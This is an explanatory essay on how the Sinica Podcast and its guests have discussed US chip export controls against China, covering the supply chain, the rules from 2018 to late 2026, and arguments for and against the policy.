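# The Sinica Podcast on US Chip Export Controls Against China

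## The podcast, its guests and the rules they discuss

The Sinica Podcast is a weekly English-language interview show on Chinese current affairs. Kaiser Kuo, a Chinese American writer and musician, started it in Beijing in 2010 and still hosts it. Since 2022 he has discussed the US export controls on semiconductors several times. Export controls are government rules that forbid selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence. Washington uses the semiconductor controls to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Kuo openly dislikes the controls, as does Paul Triolo, the technology analyst who most often joins him to discuss them.

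Kuo helped found Tang Dynasty, China's first heavy metal band, in 1989. He later reported on technology, and from 2010 to 2016 he ran international communications for Baidu, the Chinese search company that now builds its own AI models. Sinica was a side project until 2016, when the New York startup SupChina bought the show and Kuo moved back to the United States to work on it full time. SupChina renamed itself The China Project in 2022, ran out of money and announced its closure in November 2023.

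The China Project published complete transcripts of Sinica for free. The podcast now has its own subscription site, where the audio is free but full transcripts are mostly for paying subscribers. For most of the later episodes on chips, non-subscribers can read only Kuo's introduction and an answer or two, which makes it harder for them to check who said what.

### How an AI chip gets made

In July 2022 Triolo explained the chip industry to listeners country by country. The transcript, The China Project's *U.S. policy on China tech and chips*, is still a decent overview of the industry.

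Chipmaking starts with design, when a company such as Nvidia works out what a chip should do and how to lay out its circuits. The chips most used to train and run AI models are graphics processing units (GPUs). American firms lead in design, though many of them build on processor cores from Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner. They all need electronic design automation (EDA) software, and three suppliers dominate that market: Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA. Siemens EDA has a German parent, but most of its technology is American.

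Kendra Schaefer, who runs technology policy research at the advisory firm Trivium China, explained in the firm's *Weaponizing supply chains* why rivals find this software hard to copy. A modern chip has billions of transistors, and the software has to simulate how they affect one another. Chip designers also build their whole working process around one tool and hate to switch. Schaefer put the three firms' share of the Chinese market at 85 or 90 per cent.

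Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to order. The leading foundry by far is TSMC in Taiwan, which Triolo said in 2022 made 92 per cent of the world's advanced chips. Samsung in South Korea came second, and Intel was trying to catch up. Others, such as GlobalFoundries, had stopped competing because it cost too much. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process, or node, in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a more advanced process, which packs transistors more densely so that a chip does more work for less power.

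Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply many of the machines the foundry needs, and Japan supplies specialty chemicals. The best-known machines are the lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, which print circuits with ultraviolet light. The older kind uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The newer kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, is required for the most advanced nodes, and is sold only by ASML. Triolo priced one version at $150 million and the newest at about $350 million. He also said DUV machines might work down to 7 nm, which is why a ban on EUV alone would not have satisfied everyone in Washington.

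An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as well as packaging and testing. HBM is fast, stacked memory that comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Taiwan has over half the world's packaging and testing capacity, and Chinese companies entered that business early because margins were low. China also assembles many finished devices, often in plants run by Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn. Its position in the rest of the industry was uneven in 2022. It had a growing foundry, SMIC, and a memory maker, YMTC, with around 5 per cent of the market for one type of flash memory.

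A choke point is a step in the supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can cut others off. EUV lithography is the clearest example. Taiwan's chip factories are another. China also relies on them, which is supposed to deter it from attacking the island, an idea known as the "silicon shield."

### The controls since 2018

In 2018 the US Commerce Department revived a suspended order against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. This cut ZTE off from more than 200 American suppliers and left it barely able to function. In May 2019 the department put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that nobody may sell US technology to without a licence.

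The department went further in August 2020. A ban on shipments from America did not cover Huawei's best chips, which came from TSMC, so the department claimed authority over chips made in foreign factories with US technology. Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule, and it can apply to nearly every advanced factory because nearly all of them use American tools. The department also added SMIC to the Entity List and said it would refuse the company any equipment uniquely designed for nodes below 10 nm. Triolo objected that no such equipment exists, because the same machine works across many nodes.

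Those measures targeted companies by name, but on 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued rules for China as a whole. Schneider (2022) said on a rival podcast that week, in *New Tech Export Controls with Kevin Wolf*, that they ran to more than 100 pages. Miller & Chevalier's *New Export Controls Related to China and Big Changes to the EAR* (2022) lists advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment as the main targets. The rules also barred "US persons", meaning citizens, residents and companies, from helping China make advanced chips. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the US aimed to keep as large a lead as possible in key technologies, rather than a fixed lead of a few generations. Speakers on Sinica call this the Sullivan doctrine.

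The first version of the rules covered a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed down the connections and kept selling to China. The October 2023 revision dropped the second test. *Export Controls Dropped!* (Schneider, 2023) promised an explanation of "why NVIDIA got screwed". Nvidia responded with another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which was weak enough to fit the new limits. *China's Response to U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls* (Kuo, 2024) mentioned a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering curbs on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the administration imposed them in December 2024.

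US chip export policy has been harder to follow in President Trump's second term. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. In May, it also announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued in January.

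On 8 December 2025, a few weeks after meeting Xi Jinping in Busan, Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to vetted Chinese customers. The H200 is much stronger than the H20, though a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. Kuo (2025), in *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*, noted that 25 per cent would go straight to the US Treasury. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China and are subject to a 25 per cent import tariff there.

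### Where the rules stand in late 2026

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 export applications one by one, and Washington later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, as telling Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far".

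Beijing was largely responsible for the delay. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and runs its own import licence system. In August it allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

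Only a small number of H200s have reached China. By November, several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House committee records showing that American officials licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, with the entries marked "Approved, not shipped".

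The Hong Kong stockpile may be smaller than the 600,000 chips Reuters's sources estimate, or Nvidia may not yet have booked most of it as sales. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

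That same week Washington also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent time on chips they cannot import, in Malaysia for example. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced AI chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

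"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that operators run as one are counted together. Centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-based companies, and it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. Its announcement, BIS (2026), unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting the rule.

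### The guests and the episodes

Triolo appears in five of the six episodes in the table below. He spent 25 years as a research analyst for the US government, at what Kuo calls "a certain three letter agency", and then led technology policy at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. He is now a partner at DGA Albright Stonebridge Group, which advises companies, and an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute.

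He is open about his advisory work, though he has not named his clients. In 2022 he said that he dealt with them daily, and that his firm had helped a big semiconductor company answer the Commerce Department's questions about its supply chain. The China Project's *The state of China's generative AI* drew on a trip to China that was "largely client-focused". Listeners have reason to keep in mind that chip companies lose sales to the controls. His advisory work is also a good part of why he knows the industry so well.

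Kevin Xu, who joined Kuo in August 2024, worked in the Obama White House and at the Commerce Department, then at the software company GitHub. He is now an investor and writes the newsletter *Interconnected*. Kyle Chan is a fellow at the Brookings Institution who came to technology from development economics and doctoral research on railways. *Kyle Chan on the Great Reversal in Global Technology Flows* (Kuo, 2026) focuses on Western firms that now learn from Chinese ones, so the chip controls are only part of the episode's background.

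Samm Sacks studies Chinese rules on data, cybersecurity and AI. She was at Yale Law School until recently and is now a non-resident fellow at Johns Hopkins. She and Triolo recorded Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) just after attending the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The episode also covers Kimi K3, a large new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

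| Date | Guests | What prompted the episode | Free transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Paul Triolo | Reports of tighter US limits at 14 nm and on DUV machines; the CHIPS Act, a $52 billion subsidy bill, before Congress | Complete |
| About August 2023 | Paul Triolo | His trip to China, a month or so after Beijing issued interim rules on generative AI | Complete |
| 2 August 2024 (recorded) | Paul Triolo, Kevin Xu | Triolo's long article on how China's chip industry was responding to the controls | Opening only |
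| 26 December 2025 | Paul Triolo | The H200 decision; a Reuters report on Chinese work on EUV | Opening only |
| 18 February 2026 | Kyle Chan | Chan's *Financial Times* article on the "great reversal" in technology flows | Opening only |
| July 2026 | Samm Sacks, Paul Triolo | The Shanghai conference, Xi's speech there and Kimi K3 | Opening only |

Sinica's site also carries the Trivium China Podcast, a separate show. Andrew Polk, a cofounder of Trivium China, hosts it, usually with colleagues such as Schaefer, and Kuo does not take part. Trivium too sells advice to businesses and investors. Two of its episodes bear on chips and AI models. In late May 2025 Polk, Schaefer and their colleague Ether Yin discussed letters in which the Commerce Department told the EDA companies to stop supplying China, a restriction that Washington lifted that July. In July 2026 Polk and Schaefer spent part of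 an episode on Chinese controls, discussing reported talks between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu that could change how Chinese companies release their model weights.

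## The case against the controls, as made on the show

Kuo and Triolo made most of their case before the October 2022 rules. The China Project's transcript of their July 2022 conversation contains five arguments against cutting China off. Later episodes mostly update these arguments, and Triolo has developed several of them in essays.

The conversation followed a Reuters report that the Commerce Department planned tighter restrictions at 14 nm. Kuo asked why Washington cared so much about fairly old technology. Triolo said the Defense Department feared that China would put domestically made chips into supercomputers that model weapons, and that some officials simply wanted to keep China two or three generations behind. He found the weapons argument "a little problematic", partly because some of the Chinese companies involved could still order chips from Taiwan.

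### Where to draw the line

Triolo's first objection was that chipmaking machines work across many nodes, so a government can't stop a factory from making 14 nm chips by banning "14 nm machines". He expected Washington to decide factory by factory instead, so a car-chip plant or a memory maker might get its machines, but SMIC would not. He added that below 10 nm, the node matters less than a suite of technologies, including EUV and advanced packaging.

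The October rules did roughly what he expected. They restrict a machine according to what the buyer will make with it, and for logic chips, the kind that do the computing, the limit is 16/14 nm. Triolo later objected to where that limit was set. His 2024 essay in American Affairs, *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, reports that Japan and the Netherlands wanted it at 10 nm or below, and that three-way talks broke down when Washington chose 16/14. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, a 2026 essay for the Asia Society, Triolo says that nobody in the industry considered 16/14 nm advanced even in 2022, when the leaders were already at 7 and 5. *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, a 2024 follow-up in American Affairs, adds that suppliers were often unsure which buildings on a Chinese factory campus the rules covered.

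These difficulties are real, but the tools' flexibility can equally justify a wider ban. If a DUV machine bought for 28 nm work can also make 7 nm chips, a government that wants to prevent 7 nm chips has reason to worry about the 28 nm factory. By Triolo's own account, something like this happened in the summer of 2022, when reports emerged that SMIC had made chips with some layers at 7 nm on its existing DUV machines. The reports alarmed the Defense Department, and Washington set the stricter limit.

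The argument does show that officials must choose between a narrow ban on tools, which will leak, and a broad one, which will hit a lot of ordinary chipmaking. The Biden administration described its policy as "a small yard with a high fence", meaning tight protection for a few technologies. By August 2024, Kuo was telling listeners that the fence had gone up and the yard had grown too. He also quoted, with some embarrassment, the historian Niall Ferguson, whom he usually disagrees with. Ferguson had compared American policy to *The Three-Body Problem*, the Liu Cixin novel in which aliens try to halt scientific progress on Earth.

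### Lost sales and lost research

In 2022 China was building about 15 factories that might have bought DUV machines from ASML. Triolo said no other market could easily replace those orders, because a chip factory takes so much money and planning. American toolmakers would lose sales too, since a Chinese factory that couldn't get lithography machines from ASML probably wouldn't buy American equipment for the other steps. Companies put much of their Chinese revenue into research, so the industry argued, according to Triolo, that the controls would eventually weaken the firms whose lead Washington wanted to protect.

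The toolmakers had a more specific grievance with the October rules, which required Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research to pull their American staff out of Chinese factories. Japanese and Dutch companies could keep people on site until they had completed their contracts, according to Triolo's *New Era* essay in American Affairs. Some of the American firms' lost business could therefore go to allied competitors, which would not slow China. By August 2024 several members of Congress were warning that the controls had put some American toolmakers in a "death spiral".

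Companies with less revenue plausibly do less research, but this applies to Chinese companies too. Triolo said in 2022 that Huawei had gone from a $140 billion company to one heading below $100 billion, and he wrote in his 2024 essay that the lost revenue handicapped its research. From Washington's point of view, that is a success. Lost research counts against the controls only if the damage to American and allied research outweighs the damage to Chinese research, and Triolo didn't try to compare them on the show.

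The argument also depends on the claim that Chinese factories would have kept buying foreign machines for years without the controls. Triolo thinks they would have. He says Chinese chip companies largely ignored the self-sufficiency targets linked to Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial plan from 2015, and bought the best equipment they could get.

### Lighting a fire

Kuo asked Triolo to consider the controls from Beijing's point of view. He said Chinese leaders had every reason to think that the United States wanted to eliminate their country as a serious technological competitor. Even if Americans elected a more relaxed president in 2024, he said, the next one could reverse course four years later. He asked whether Washington was "lighting a fire" under China's efforts to do without foreign suppliers.

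"Absolutely, of course," Triolo said, but he spent more time on his doubts. He wasn't convinced that state-directed industrial policy would "produce a winner", especially in an industry cut off from foreign research and customers. Chinese chip companies had almost unlimited cash but were short of experienced people and of the demanding customers who help a manufacturer improve. He said China would also need entrepreneurs with good incentives, workers who can change jobs easily and flexible capital markets, and he wasn't sure how it would get them. He thought rebuilding the entire industry inside China was "virtually impossible", and said that the person who briefs Xi on chips knew this too.

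Kuo also feared that the controls would push China into more industrial espionage, which Americans already complain about. Triolo disagreed, replying that "stealing IP is not a business model". Much of the knowledge in a chip factory is never written down, he said, and engineers learn it by running the machines. He accepted that some theft might follow, and that it could further widen the break between the two countries.

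These doubts weaken the argument about the fire. If China can't rebuild the industry, Washington has provoked it into a very expensive failure, which some supporters of the controls would happily accept. The controls backfire only if the extra effort produces chips that China would not otherwise have made, or would have made much later.

It is also unclear whether Washington or Beijing started the decoupling. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the turning point in Chinese thinking through policies from 2018 to 2022. Those policies came before the October rules, but the period starts in the year of the ZTE order, so earlier American pressure may still be responsible. The Hudson Institute, a more hawkish think tank, argues that Beijing was pursuing decoupling on its own terms long before Trump first took office.

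Triolo reasonably replies that Beijing's wishes were never enough, because Chinese companies preferred foreign suppliers until they could no longer rely on them. An industry insider told him that SMIC's work on advanced chips probably "would have gone nowhere if Huawei had not lost access to TSMC". The American rules left Huawei needing a new manufacturer, and SMIC gained the customer with difficult designs that it needed. This is only one insider's opinion, but it explains how the controls could speed up Chinese progress even if Beijing became no more determined.

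Kuo has since gone further than Triolo did in 2022. In an April 2025 talk at Carnegie Mellon University, which Sinica (2025) published in full, he called the controls "a feckless policy that forced the frog to leap". He bet that within a decade China would have leapfrogged the United States, as he thinks it did in mobile payments and high-speed rail. He admitted that it was still unclear how much the controls had slowed China. His bigger complaint was that Americans may have used up their leverage while the Chinese threat was still hypothetical, and so helped make it real.

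### What Beijing built in response

When Triolo returned to the show with Kevin Xu in August 2024, he had a detailed account of the Chinese response. Kuo based much of the episode on the *New Era* essay, in which Triolo describes "China Semiconductor Industry Policy 3.0".

Chinese officials had previously tried letting scientists lead, then using market forces through a national investment fund. Neither had delivered enough, and the fund had collapsed into a corruption investigation. The new policy, as Triolo pieced it together, puts a small group under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang in charge of the industry. State institutes are supposed to do more basic research and pass the results to companies faster. According to press reports, Huawei, SMIC, YMTC and the toolmakers Naura and AMEC would be the first to benefit. Beijing also supports RISC-V, an open chip architecture that could reduce China's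 reliance on Arm and on the x86 designs used in most PCs. Triolo thinks the most important part is the partnerships between the state and private companies, with Huawei far ahead of the rest.

The factories are meant to replace foreign machines in stages. SMIC and its suppliers first assemble a 40 nm production line that is largely free of American equipment, check that it works at high volume, and then do the same at 28 nm, 14 nm and eventually 7 nm. ASML's DUV machines stay in place until SMEE, China's leading lithography company, can supply replacements. Triolo thought that if all this went well, China would have some success with commercial EUV production between 2027 and 2030.

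He acknowledged that it would be hard. Four Japanese firms supplied over 70 per cent of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography needs, and for the most advanced kinds Chinese suppliers met less than 2 per cent of their country's demand. Factories also had to keep their foreign machines running without reliable access to spare parts and software updates. But he believed Chinese engineers would find a way, because "there is no single path to achieving technological performance levels". For instance, they could make up for weaker chips with better packaging or system design.

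Several routes may lead to a chip that is good enough for a phone or a data centre, but they differ in cost and in how many working chips they produce. Chinese companies can work around the controls and still face high costs. Triolo himself said in mid-2026 on a separate podcast, AI Proem's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, that SMIC's DUV machines reach their limit at 7 nm, or perhaps 5.

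The essay also relies on unnamed industry insiders and on long discussions with a pseudonymous X user, @tphuang. Triolo hedges accordingly, and at least one of his guesses proved wrong. He had expected Beijing to put a big state-owned conglomerate in charge, but in the follow-up American Affairs essay that November, he reported that Huawei was in charge instead, with what one observer called "a blank check" from China's planning agency.

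This partly addresses his doubts from 2022. Huawei is a private company with products to sell and an urgent need for chips, which is closer to the kind of business he had said China needed. However, open-ended state funding does little to impose market discipline.

Xu also looked for evidence of Beijing's priorities in the decision from the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a major policy meeting that had just taken place. The decision mentioned AI many times but generative AI only once, in a section about governing cyberspace, alongside the management of public opinion. On this reading, Chinese leaders in mid-2024 were at least as concerned with policing chatbots as with racing to develop them. A word search of one document is weak evidence, but the result fits badly with the idea that Beijing had already staked everything on generative AI.

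### The silicon shield

The silicon shield depends on China needing Taiwan's factories, and Triolo argued in 2022 that American policy was removing that need. Huawei had already lost access to TSMC, and some members of Congress wanted to cut off every Chinese AI company on the Entity List too. Washington had also pressed TSMC to build an advanced factory in the United States. Taiwan's government would never allow one on the mainland, where TSMC's plants were at around 28 nm. He said it looked to Beijing as if the Americans were "peeling off" Taiwan and its most valuable industry.

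Triolo said nobody expected China to invade over chips alone. He called the issue an "unknown red line" because outsiders couldn't tell how much it mattered to Xi. His main evidence at the time was that Chinese academics had started to call for keeping Taiwan in China's supply chain. Stronger evidence came in April 2024, when Xi criticised the controls in a call with Biden. According to Triolo's follow-up essay, Xi apparently put them nearly on a par with American support for Taiwanese independence.

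The controls may well have made Beijing angrier about Taiwan, but it is harder to show that they made an attack more attractive.

Chinese companies' need for TSMC is only part of what deters a war over Taiwan. As of early 2024, firms not on the Entity List, such as Xiaomi and Lenovo, could still order chips from TSMC. A war would also wreck the world economy, including China's, and the controls do little to change that. In the Carnegie Mellon talk, Kuo himself cited a Bloomberg estimate that a war would cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of global output.

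The argument is also in tension with the Hudson Institute's claim that Beijing has long planned to make its own advanced chips. If that claim is right, the shield would have weakened anyway, and the controls can at most have made this happen sooner.

### Costs that nobody had counted

Triolo's "bottom line" in July 2022 was that "nobody has run the numbers on this". As far as he could tell, no one in government had compared the security gained from the restrictions with the cost to American companies and the rest of the industry.

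Triolo used the global chip shortage as an example of how large the harm from the controls could be, and how hard it was to measure. After Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, other Chinese companies feared they would be next and began stockpiling chips. Some people in the industry told Triolo that this stockpiling had started the whole shortage, while others thought it accounted for perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of it. Finding out would take purchasing records from companies all over the world, which nobody had.

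In his 2026 essay, Triolo still objects that the government did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 rules. By then he could cite a New York Fed study of the costs to American suppliers, but he says officials still can't explain what the controls have slowed or what the United States has gained.

It's fair to ask any government to measure a policy's benefits, but an unmeasured benefit may still be large. Supporters of the controls hope to make China less dangerous in a future war, and nobody agrees on how to put a price on that. The critics haven't produced a full calculation of their own.

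Triolo has also pointed to other harms. American engineers who had to leave Chinese factories can no longer see what goes on inside them. More seriously, Beijing has learned to use export controls itself. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earth elements and for magnets made with them, which American missile guidance systems need. Triolo blames the chip controls for this. They may well have encouraged Beijing to develop its own controls, but Beijing imposed the licence rules two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so the chip controls can't be the only cause.

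Despite these objections, Triolo doesn't want to abolish export controls. He wants officials to update the limits regularly with technical advice from industry. He is also interested in the sliding-scale approach that Sullivan rejected in 2022, which would let American companies sell China better chips as the frontier advances.

### The H200 and the pull of the market

Trump's decision to allow H200 sales looked much like a step towards a sliding scale. On the December 2025 episode, Triolo told Kuo that the decision would let some Chinese developers keep using American technology to train and run their models in China and possibly in data centres abroad. He dismissed the idea that it would give China a strategic advantage, since it did not include Blackwell chips.

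He also said that the H200 was "certainly better" than what most Chinese companies had. Whether that amounts to a strategic advantage depends on what a Chinese developer can do with a large number of H200s. The chip is a generation behind Blackwell, but several thousand of them can still do a great deal of work. Kuo remarked that he hadn't seen Trump's announcement change anyone's mind. Supporters of the controls opposed the sale, and critics of the controls welcomed it.

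Kyle Chan argues from trade in general. When he appeared on the show in February 2026, Kuo summarised his view that scale, market incentives and complementary technology keep pulling the two countries back together. Chan (2025) makes the full argument in *US-China recoupling in an age of decoupling*, an essay for his own newsletter. He starts from the gravity model, in which trade between two countries grows with the size of their economies and shrinks with the distance between them. The United States and China both have enormous economies, and container shipping has made the distance matter less. As China becomes more advanced, he expects the relationship to look more like America's with Europe or Japan.

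The two countries are also good at different things. Chinese developers like Nvidia's chips and American coding tools. American robotics labs buy Chinese parts and do research on a humanoid robot, priced under $20,000, from the Chinese company Unitree. Amazon and Microsoft host Chinese AI models on their cloud services. Chan points to smuggled Nvidia chips as a sign of how badly people want to trade despite their governments. He accepts that new ties can become choke points, but he expects the desire to trade to grow.

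Chan is persuasive about trade as a whole and less so about advanced chips. In a gravity model, raising the cost of trade between two countries has the same effect as putting more distance between them, and an export ban raises it a great deal. Washington can also police a few chip designers and toolmakers far more easily than thousands of firms selling robot parts. Demand for Nvidia's chips explains why people smuggle them, but smugglers may not be able to supply enough for a large data centre. As Chan notes, Beijing is going "all-out" to replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones, so both governments are working against the pull toward trade that he describes.

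## The case for the controls, and how the show treated it

Defenders generally accept that the controls reduce American companies' sales and anger Beijing, but they think a bigger lead in computing is worth it. Jake Sullivan gave the official reasoning at a summit on emerging technologies on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the October rules.

### As large a lead as possible

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" because progress in them speeds up progress in other fields. He said the old "sliding scale" approach was no longer suitable and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in advanced logic and memory chips. If the limit on sales stays fixed while American chips improve, the gap between those chips and the ones China can buy widens every year.

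Sullivan also cited Russia, saying that allied sanctions had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment and that well-designed export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time. His remarks would not have reassured Chinese officials who suspected the US of wanting to hold their country back.

The Commerce Department gave more specific military reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) says China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and decisions, improve autonomous weapons and monitor its own citizens. The rule itself, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also cites military-civil fusion, China's strategy of using civilian technology to strengthen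 its armed forces. At a briefing on 13 October, officials tied the rules to Sullivan's aim of having the largest possible lead, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022).

In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022), Kevin Wolf explained how the two aims fit together. He is a former export control official whose law firm clients include many of the affected companies. Since the 1990s, officials had mostly looked for a direct link between a product and a weapon, such as a part that works at a military radar frequency. The October rules apply several steps earlier, because modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which need special machines and people who know how to run them. Wolf acknowledged that most uses of the restricted products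 are commercial, but he saw nothing in the rule to suggest a purely economic goal.

Each step in Wolf's argument is reasonable, but officials could extend the same reasoning to almost any advanced industry. This helps explain why critics expected the "small yard" of restricted technologies to keep growing.

### Quality times quantity

The argument about AI goes further than weapons. Chris McGuire makes it in the most detail. He worked on technology policy at the National Security Council for almost three years under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He helped develop the policy he is defending, which is as relevant to judging his argument as Triolo's work for companies is to judging Triolo's.

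McGuire described the reasoning behind the controls in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. In 2021 and 2022, officials relied on the "scaling laws", the observation that AI models get better as developers train them with more computing power. Some of his colleagues were certain that the trend would continue. McGuire thought it was a strong possibility, but he says they all expected the controls to be worthwhile either way. The rules came out weeks before ChatGPT, when few people outside the AI labs were planning for the trend to continue.

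In autumn 2025, on the *AI Hardware Net Assessment* episode of Jordan Schneider's podcast ChinaTalk, McGuire said he compares the two countries by multiplying the performance of each chip by the number of chips. If one country's chips are five times as fast and it makes ten times as many, it has fifty times as much new computing power. Developers can link weaker chips together, and McGuire generously assumes that China loses no performance by doing so. But China still needs enough chips, and he estimates that Huawei produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

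McGuire adds that demand for computing power keeps rising. His *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. A Chinese lab with the same chips as last year therefore falls further behind, even if it wastes nothing. He thinks that China already matches or beats the US in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and that chips are therefore the only advantage Washington has left to protect.

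This is why he opposed the H200 decision so strongly. He assumed sales of three million H200s in 2026 and calculated that they would give China more computing power than it could make domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. Actual deliveries have been far smaller, but the reasoning also applies to smaller sales, especially when American companies can't get all the chips they want.

McGuire also doesn't think vetting the buyers solves the military problem, because if Alibaba runs its shopping business on Nvidia chips, more Chinese chips are left for the army. He expects armed forces to use AI for logistics, hacking and drones that can work together without a radio link, all of which need a lot of computing power.

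Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, made a similar case about the weaker H20 in August 2025, on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. The H20 is about seven times slower at arithmetic than Nvidia's older H100, so it is a poor chip for training. But it moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which matters a great deal when running a finished model. Newer models reason at length before answering, which made the H20 more useful than when Nvidia designed it. Heim worried most about how many H20s China would get. He said a few thousand would hardly matter, but a million would be five times the number of AI chips that the Commerce Department thought China could make that year.

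Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University and the author of *Chip War*, a history of the industry, appeared with Heim but was more interested in political influence. He argued that if other countries come to depend on Chinese AI models and cloud services, Beijing will gain power over them at Washington's expense. He thought both sides of the H20 debate wanted to prevent that, one by limiting China's computing power and the other by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

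### Would sales slow Huawei down?

Critics say the controls give Huawei a protected market. Heim replied that Beijing treats a domestic chip industry as an "existential priority" and will build one whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell. Intel can still sell ordinary processors in China, but he believed its share was falling because Beijing had steered government buyers towards Chinese processors. Huawei also needs phone chips, so SMIC has reason to improve its manufacturing even without orders for AI chips. Chinese developers who rely on Nvidia's software would find it painful to switch, but Heim regarded this as a one-time difficulty.

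McGuire pointed out that Beijing could make sure Chinese companies bought every chip Huawei produced, then let Nvidia supply the rest. Nvidia's chips would then add their full computing power to China's total, and Huawei would lose no sales. People who want to sell chips without helping China much are counting on Nvidia's chips to replace Huawei's instead, which would slow Huawei down and add less to China's computing power.

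Beijing's behaviour since then has partly supported the defenders. It held back most of the H200s that Washington had approved, which is what a government committed to self-reliance might do. As a result, though, the sales have added much less computing power than McGuire feared. In 2025 he thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Its reluctance over the much stronger H200 makes that harder to believe, unless Beijing is holding out for Blackwell.

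The defenders' claim that Beijing wanted self-reliance all along is weaker. Sullivan was already describing a rival willing to spend "nearly limitless resources" before the October rules, but that was an American official's judgement, made years after Washington had acted against ZTE and Huawei. Made in China 2025 is better evidence because it predates those actions, although Triolo says chip companies largely ignored its targets. Heim accepted that American policy had in effect pushed Huawei to make its own chips. His stronger point was that there is no going back. Even if Washington helped to start China's drive for self-reliance, selling chips to China now may not stop it.

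### Bad policy or bad enforcement?

McGuire told ChinaTalk that the first version of the controls contained "some big fundamental errors" and that the government was slow to fix them. Companies lobbied against tighter rules, allies had to agree, and the technology changed while officials were still drafting. China could buy high-bandwidth memory freely until December 2024. McGuire also says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei's AI processors in 2023 and 2024.

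Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, was surprised to hear that a Chinese lab could legally train a model entirely on American cloud services. He asked whether this loophole was now bigger than the part of the policy that officials enforced. McGuire said he thought it was, given how capable AI had become.

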